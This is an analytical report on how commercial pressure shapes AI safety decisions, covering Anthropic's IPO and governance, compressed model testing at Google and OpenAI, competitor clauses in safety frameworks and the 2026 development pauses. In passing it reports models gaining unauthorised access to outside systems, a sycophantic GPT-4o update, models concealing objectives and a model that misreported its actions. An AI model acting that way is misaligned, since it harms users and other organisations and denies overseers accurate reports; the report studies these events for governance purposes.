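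Their existing shares matter far more than their pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of Anthropic and that Forbes estimated his wealth at $19.8 billion at the IPO price. A 0.1% rise in the share price is worth more to him than everything he received in 2025. The seven founders have made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity. Even if Amodei keeps only a fifth of his, a 1% change in the price is worth about $40 million to him.

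These holdings would also far outweigh an ordinary safety bonus. If the board made a tenth of Amodei's 2025 pay depend on safety, he would lose $1.8 million by missing the target, and a rise of about 0.01% in the share price would make up for it. A safety condition would have to apply to a founder's shares, or to his job, to compete with the reward for growth.

On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, and trading was due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), the company sold 956,351,354 shares, which brought in about $79.4 billion before underwriting fees. Existing shareholders sold another 23,648,646, exactly seven times the 3,378,378 shares each founder planned to sell, so the founders were probably the only other sellers. At $83, each founder would have received about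 $280 million.

### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, who can replace its chief executive. Shareholders have much less power at Anthropic. The founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of four founders decides how to vote it. The share gives them no claim on profits.

However, the founders can't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, and Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, has joined. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than one for AI safety. He also says the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets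 them vote on only a few matters.

The Trust can influence a launch mainly by replacing directors, which is a slow way to settle a dispute over one model. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee currently consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

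Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warns investors its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Investors ordered several times as many shares as were on offer and paid more than the planned range of $70 to $78. They may have decided that the founders would rarely sacrifice profit, or that the company was attractive anyway.

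These arrangements protect the founders from investors who want a faster launch, but they don't make the founders slow down. A higher share price also benefits the mission, so even a founder who cared only about charity would have a reason to want the company to grow. Anthropic has given a public benefit subsidiary 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, and the board may add to the subsidiary's holdings each time the share price rises by another 50%.

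Amazon owns about 11% of Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns about 10%, mostly without voting rights. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race becomes less dangerous when teams mind less about losing. Google would mind less about losing to a company it partly owns, so its stake could slightly reduce the pressure on it to race. The stake also gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly.

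### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which in theory gives safety a defender whose first duty isn't to investors. Axios nevertheless considered Anthropic's legal duty to balance different interests more significant than OpenAI's foundation.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, but Sam Altman then said it wouldn't happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters expects the listing as early as 2027. A private company doesn't have to explain a weak quarter to public shareholders, but it still has to persuade private investors to pay for its computing. Outsiders also learn less about what its executives earn.

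Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are the dominant founders of Meta and SpaceX. They can delay a product without fearing an investor revolt, but they can also ignore investors who ask for more caution. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Protection from shareholders, which Anthropic's founders also have, therefore helps safety only when the founder is more careful than the shareholders would be.

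The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that SpaceX has promised Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it settles a million people on Mars. The first target rewards growth, as the IPO condition at Anthropic does, and the second is unrelated to how carefully xAI tests its models.

### The price of a week's delay

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $1.3 billion a week. If a finished model would add 5% to that, the company loses about $65 million in sales each week it withholds the model. The 5% is an assumption, not a figure from the prospectus, and the table shows how the loss changes at other percentages.

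| Revenue the model would add | One week | Two weeks | Thirteen weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13 million | $26 million | $170 million |
| 5% | $65 million | $130 million | $848 million |
| 20% | $261 million | $522 million | $3.4 billion |

The lost profit is smaller than the lost sales because serving customers costs money. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for computing to serve customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, losing $65 million in sales reduces profit by about $43 million.

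Anthropic can afford a 13-week delay. Mowshowitz estimates its money in hand before the IPO at $131 billion, more than 150 times the loss from such a delay in the 5% case. Delaying a model that doesn't use computing more efficiently could have almost no direct cost, since Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. Some new models do free up capacity, though. The company says Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

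A delay would cost more if customers stayed away for longer. If it led them to move 1% of their spending to a rival for a year, Anthropic would lose about $680 million at its third-quarter pace, as much as it would lose from ten weeks of delay in the 5% case. Shareholders could lose more if the share price fell. The IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost them $15 billion, including nearly $200 million for each founder.

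Commercial pressure on a release depends more on whether customers and investors expect the company to catch up after a delay than on the sales it loses while it waits. An executive who thinks a two-week delay will cost $130 million can easily justify it to prevent a serious accident. The expected loss is much larger if the executive thinks the delay will convince investors that the company has fallen behind.

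### Commercial rewards for safety

Safety can also help a company sell its models. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year. Customers that large can ask hard questions about reliability and leave if the answers are bad.

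But buyers don't reward every kind of safety work. A bank that uses Claude to write software wants it to follow instructions and leave other systems alone. The bank gains little from a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and may dislike one that occasionally blocks its own work. Preventing misuse can also mean turning away revenue. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates customers violating its terms of service accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. Based on third-quarter revenue, that is $65 million to $91 million a week. These customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop those developers, apart from safety.

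Anthropic also has a strong reason to ensure that the models its staff use are safe, since Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could undermine its research and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or future models. The company adds that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Such a fault would harm the company directly, but it might not discover the fault in time to change a release decision.

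Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. Anthropic says people could sue it over harm from its models, and that a catastrophe would cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic would be liable for the rest. At a value of $1.5 trillion, it has much more to lose from a lawsuit than it did as a small start-up, though a large enough catastrophe would still cost more than it could pay.

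Investors seem to have tolerated the accidents so far. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in sessions that involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Investors still paid more than the planned price. They might have paid even more without the incidents, and they would probably react differently to an accident that hurt people.

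Researchers who care about safety may prefer a careful employer, which is the basis of Amodei's "race to the top". Anthropic's revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over the past year, so it can afford to compete hard for researchers. A company that loses a senior researcher over a rushed launch may find it hard to repair the damage with money, but its rivals can offer candidates shares that are rising quickly in value as well as good safety practices.

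### Telling the motives apart

If personal gain drives decisions, executives should hurry most when their own awards depend on growth or just before they can sell shares. Forbes estimates that each of Anthropic's founders is worth about $20 billion, so differences in wealth can't explain a disagreement among them about a launch. The founders keep their votes after selling or giving away up to 98% of the shares they held at the IPO. If they became much more cautious after parting with most of their shares, that would suggest money had influenced them before.

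A company that puts revenue first should accept profitable work unless it threatens larger profits elsewhere. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warns that the dispute could also drive away commercial customers. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk money for a principle. But that principle concerned who may use a model and for what, and a company can be firm about that while still releasing models as fast as possible.

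Anthropic believed it should be among the leaders in AI before it had most of its wealth. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the company's view that leading on safety requires building advanced models. In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, the technology writer Molly White quotes a commentator who considers such beliefs sincere and thinks they excuse "decision after decision". That seems plausible, and it means sincerity should not reassure outsiders much, because people who believe the world is safer with them in front can justify almost any launch. They may also find the belief easier to hold when it makes them billionaires.

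A company that races only to keep careless developers from leading should slow down when it has a comfortable lead, or when its closest rival adopts safeguards it considers adequate, whereas a company that races for revenue would keep going. Support for a pause that binds every company is weaker evidence of motive, because such a pause would protect the leader's market position as well as the public. Anthropic could make its claim to the first motive easier to check by saying in advance how large a lead, or which safeguards at a rival, would be enough for it to delay a model.

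## Launch dates against testing time

An executive's motives are hard to observe from outside, but the time a company gives its testers sometimes becomes public. A test is compressed if the company shortens it to meet a launch date. Companies also shorten tests by improving their methods, for instance by using software to put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon instead of having people type them by hand.

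The number of days alone doesn't show whether testing was compressed, since twelve testers working for one week put in as many hours as one tester working for twelve weeks. Better signs are that the company fixed the launch date before it had any results, or that testers skipped checks they would have run with more time. They may also have tested an earlier version than the one customers get, or finished too late for a bad result to change the launch.

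The best-documented launches took place between 2022 and 2025. Google and OpenAI have adopted or revised safety frameworks since the earliest of these launches, so the cases are better evidence of how deadlines affect testing than of what either company does now.

### Bard and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind it but had no consumer chatbot, partly because it was cautious about the technology. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". A Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), describes what followed at Google, based on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

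Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. Lowering the score required in a category saves time without shortening any test. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that some compromises might be necessary. She suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Products still had to score 100% on child safety.

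Google then asked employees to try Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. One wrote that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said its scuba diving advice "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February 2023 an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it. In March, Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

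People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Bard opened to the public that month. Employees said the leaders believed people would forgive faults in an "experiment".

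Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw benefits in the code red, and engineers had previously struggled to get access to Google's best models. Google also faced a real competitive threat, since Samsung was reportedly considering replacing it with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices.

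The documents are good evidence that Google relaxed its standards because of a rival. They don't show that Google shortened its testing, because Bloomberg didn't report how long the reviewers had. The reviewers had enough time to reach a conclusion and the leaders launched anyway, so more days of testing wouldn't have helped much.

### Missed reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial, former staff and directors described how the group worked. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission.

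Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the incident was one of the red flags that led the nonprofit's directors to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

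Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No." Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. She sent the model to the board to be safe.

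Murati spoke under oath, which makes her account more reliable than an anonymous quotation. She runs a competing company, but hostility to Altman doesn't easily explain her testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023. If she is right, the model got its review only because one executive checked.

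OpenAI's directors sometimes heard about launches too late to do anything. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, another director, said the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that nobody had told it about the launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner's account doesn't depend on hers. A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board couldn't trust the information it received.

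Altman disputed Musk's version of the company's history, testifying that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors could consider its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The court therefore never decided whose account of the safety reviews was right.

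A safety review may not be very rigorous even when it happens. Toner called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", since there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Without an agreed method, a reviewer has difficulty proving that a test needs another two weeks.

### One week for GPT-4o

The clearest case of compressed testing was OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post*, in an article the *Sun Journal* republished, that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a party for the product before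 testing began.

The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

In April the representative and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to analyse the results.

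The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad result would have changed the product instead of the launch date, so nobody would have had to choose between cancelling a launch and ignoring a warning. But the plan could only work if a week was long enough to find a problem and the advisers had time to understand it, and OpenAI had shortened the time for both.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The company promised to allow more time in future.

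This evidence is stronger than most because the company's own representative confirmed that testing was compressed into one week. However, the article doesn't name a rival that OpenAI was trying to beat, and nobody in it says the tests missed a catastrophic danger. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and were dismayed mainly that OpenAI treated a new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

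William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI three months before GPT-4o launched, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His account makes it less likely that GPT-4o was an isolated case.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from several months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests considered them less thorough than before, according to the article's opening, which Goldbach (2025) quotes in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". The City AM article names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of.

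OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which can't show how long the testers had.

Automation could account for much of the reduction. GPT-4 is also a high bar for comparison, because a company has more to learn about a much more capable model than about a modest update. But two of the complaints concern what OpenAI tested, and automation doesn't address them.

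OpenAI ran tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. This lets testing start earlier, but the results may not apply to the version that customers receive. A former technical employee called it bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. In its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and notes that exact performance may vary with the final parameters. Whether the difference matters depends on how much a late change can alter a model's behaviour.

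The other complaint is about fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on a particular subject. Someone could fine-tune a model on biology, for example, in order to misuse it, so testers need to know how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific tasks, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. The Decoder found that the o3-mini safety report mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing them, but if it skipped them, faster software doesn't explain why.

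METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had a similar experience with o3, a larger reasoning model that OpenAI released that spring. It said it had "relatively little time" for its tests, less than for the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. But METR also warned that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as The Decoder reports.

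A deadline can also limit which questions testers ask. Later in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to help determine whether an attacker could fine-tune it to a dangerous level. OpenAI told METR that recommendations would be in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting criticism of its methods, but the terms excluded any advice to run a longer experiment. A longer experiment would have been most valuable for this kind of release, because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

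OpenAI has also kept testing a product after launch. It first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI says it then did more human and automated testing before giving the tool to more people. A staged launch lets a company meet its launch date while exposing fewer users to problems the first tests missed.

### The update that flattered users

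On April 24, 2025, two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could affect users' mental health and lead them to depend on the model emotionally.

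When OpenAI refines a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

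The company then reviewed the update in several ways:

- Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide.
- Expert testers held long conversations with the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
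- In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. So the company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' unease. It launched because users had responded well, and it now says that was "the wrong call".

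The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had taught the model to win users' approval, and the test showed that they did approve. Running the same test for another month might have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the fault.

Small tests also miss rare harms. Suppose, as an invented example, that an update leads one user in 5,000 to make a dangerous decision each week. In an A/B test with 10,000 people, about two would be harmed each week, and the update's approval ratings could still be excellent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 100,000 people harmed each week.

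OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That quick discovery supports an argument for releasing products early, since users exposed in days a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2023. "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of the approach it criticises. The people who relied on the model over that weekend hadn't agreed to be testers, and the method works best when a company can quickly withdraw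 the product, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT but not with gpt-oss.

By the definition above, this wasn't a compressed test. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, and the planned checks took place. If there was any commercial pressure, it came through how OpenAI measured success. OpenAI says the things its A/B tests track include "usage patterns", ratings and users' preferences between versions.

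A company can track usage without having a usage target, which is a goal for how many people use a product or how often. But a target would make such results harder to ignore. A manager who wanted to delay the update would have had to rely on a tester's feeling that something was off, despite a chart that showed users were happy. A usage target also applies to every update, while the pressure from a launch date ends once the date has passed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. It expected this one to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

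OpenAI's account is credible because it's detailed and embarrassing to the company. But OpenAI chose which facts to include, and the testers don't give their own version of events.

Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. More importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B results look good. That gives a tester's judgement a chance against a favourable chart. Inaccurate reports to users, one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, are the sort of behaviour the promise covers. (GPT-6.1 Astra is a later model than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed in August.)

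### Launches without a record

Outsiders know about these cases because employees spoke to reporters, a co-founder sued or users noticed something wrong. Companies also announce some delays. In August 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for fear that hackers would use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A launch that happens on time and causes no trouble attracts no such attention, regardless of how long the testers had.

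This makes it easy to misjudge the effect of compressed tests. Suppose a company launches 20 models and compresses the tests for 15. If a fifth of the launches in each group go wrong, the public hears about three failures after compressed tests and only one after a full test. Compression looks dangerous, although the failure rate is the same in both groups. People can also make the opposite mistake, because a hurried test may miss a flaw that does harm for months before anyone connects it with the model.

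The known cases are good evidence that a rival or a date can influence a release decision, since Google lowered a pass mark after ChatGPT appeared and OpenAI planned a launch party before it had test results. They don't show how often this happens, or how much harm longer tests would have prevented. To find out, researchers would need to know, for every launch, including the uneventful ones, when the company fixed the date, when the final version was ready, how long testers worked on it, which checks they dropped and what they advised. Companies already publish many of their test results in system cards, and adding the dates would take little extra work.

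## Promises to hold back, and the pauses of 2026

A company can also decide, before it has a launch date to protect, what would make it delay a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both published promises of this kind in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay its release or development until certain safeguards are in place. People can agree on such a plan even if they disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive.

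Such a promise is hardest to keep when a rival builds an equally dangerous model without the safeguards. Some frameworks therefore have a competitor clause, which lets a company respond to its rivals' actions by relaxing its own safeguards or continuing without a pause.

### What the clauses say

OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

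- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only models that a rival releases. The framework itself also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, though it's hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm the safeguards on those models.

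The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 10% chance of a major attack within a year. OpenAI might find that weaker safeguards on its own model add only half a percentage point, and two more companies could then find the same about theirs. Each of the three could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 11.5%.

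The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival is more useful. If every company kept it, safeguards could fall no further than just above those of the most careless developer.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. A safeguard can therefore seem less worthwhile once a competitor sells a similar model, and OpenAI wouldn't need to invoke the clause or announce anything.

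In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

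Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which its policy roughly defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

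Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are similarly advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic would not have to delay in that case, because it would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. It also concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

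These promises may soon apply. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold is slightly different, since it concerns AI capabilities as a whole and compares them with an earlier period. But the two measures are close enough that Anthropic should explain whether it thinks it has reached the threshold, and why.

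### Is a lone pause worthwhile?

Anthropic justifies its clause by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused and the others didn't, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

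*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the same essay replies that the old policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one is a massive change. This seems right, because Anthropic's board has to approve a revision to the policy and the company has to publish it. Anthropic can use an exception already in the policy without either step.

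Competitor clauses can also trigger one another, which makes a pause a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the others cooperate too. If three companies each promise to pause only if the other two do, and one suspects another of continuing in secret, all three can continue development without breaking their promises.

Still, a conditional promise can do more good than an unconditional one if rivals can check it. When a company will pause only if its rivals do, they have a reason to pause, because doing so slows a competitor. They gain nothing by pausing if the company will pause anyway. At present, though, companies mostly can't see each other's safeguards.

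The argument against a company pausing alone also depends on the length of the pause. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead when it resumes.

### OpenAI stops work

OpenAI's pauses began after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards for a test to measure their full abilities, and the models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

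In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a different model that it was still developing. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It hadn't formally classified the model as Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt didn't apply yet.

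Later that month, the company disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time, along with many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said people couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

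OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, its rules for dangerous models, while it had one waiting for release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The promise to halt probably slowed the company down, but it couldn't stop a launch for long because OpenAI also decided which safeguards would be enough.

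The pause from September 20 to October 1 was broader, since it covered evaluation as well as training. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Brockman has also said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for a security sprint (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

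Outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI for what stopped and when. The company didn't name its embedded evaluators until November, after these pauses had ended. But its account of the September pause includes an embarrassing fault in its own network, so the company is unlikely to have invented the pause for publicity.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a new product but could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cited the decision in November as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Customers can see that the model isn't on sale, but they can't easily check why, because OpenAI normally publishes its test results at launch. OpenAI said the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation or report accurately what it had done. That reason is specific and unflattering, so it seems less likely that the company shelved the model because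 it cost too much to run and then called the decision a safety measure.

### Anthropic holds back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos and said it was too dangerous for the public. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held it back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His post is quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

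The delay therefore began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The new policy didn't stop the company from holding a model back, and it may have described quite well what the company was willing to do, which was to give up part of a lead to be cautious.

Anthropic kept selling other models, and its customers were using Opus 4.7 by May. Anyone could see from April that Mythos wasn't on general sale, but only Anthropic knows whether it could have launched the model in February. Holding back a launch also protects the public only if the company can keep the model secure, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

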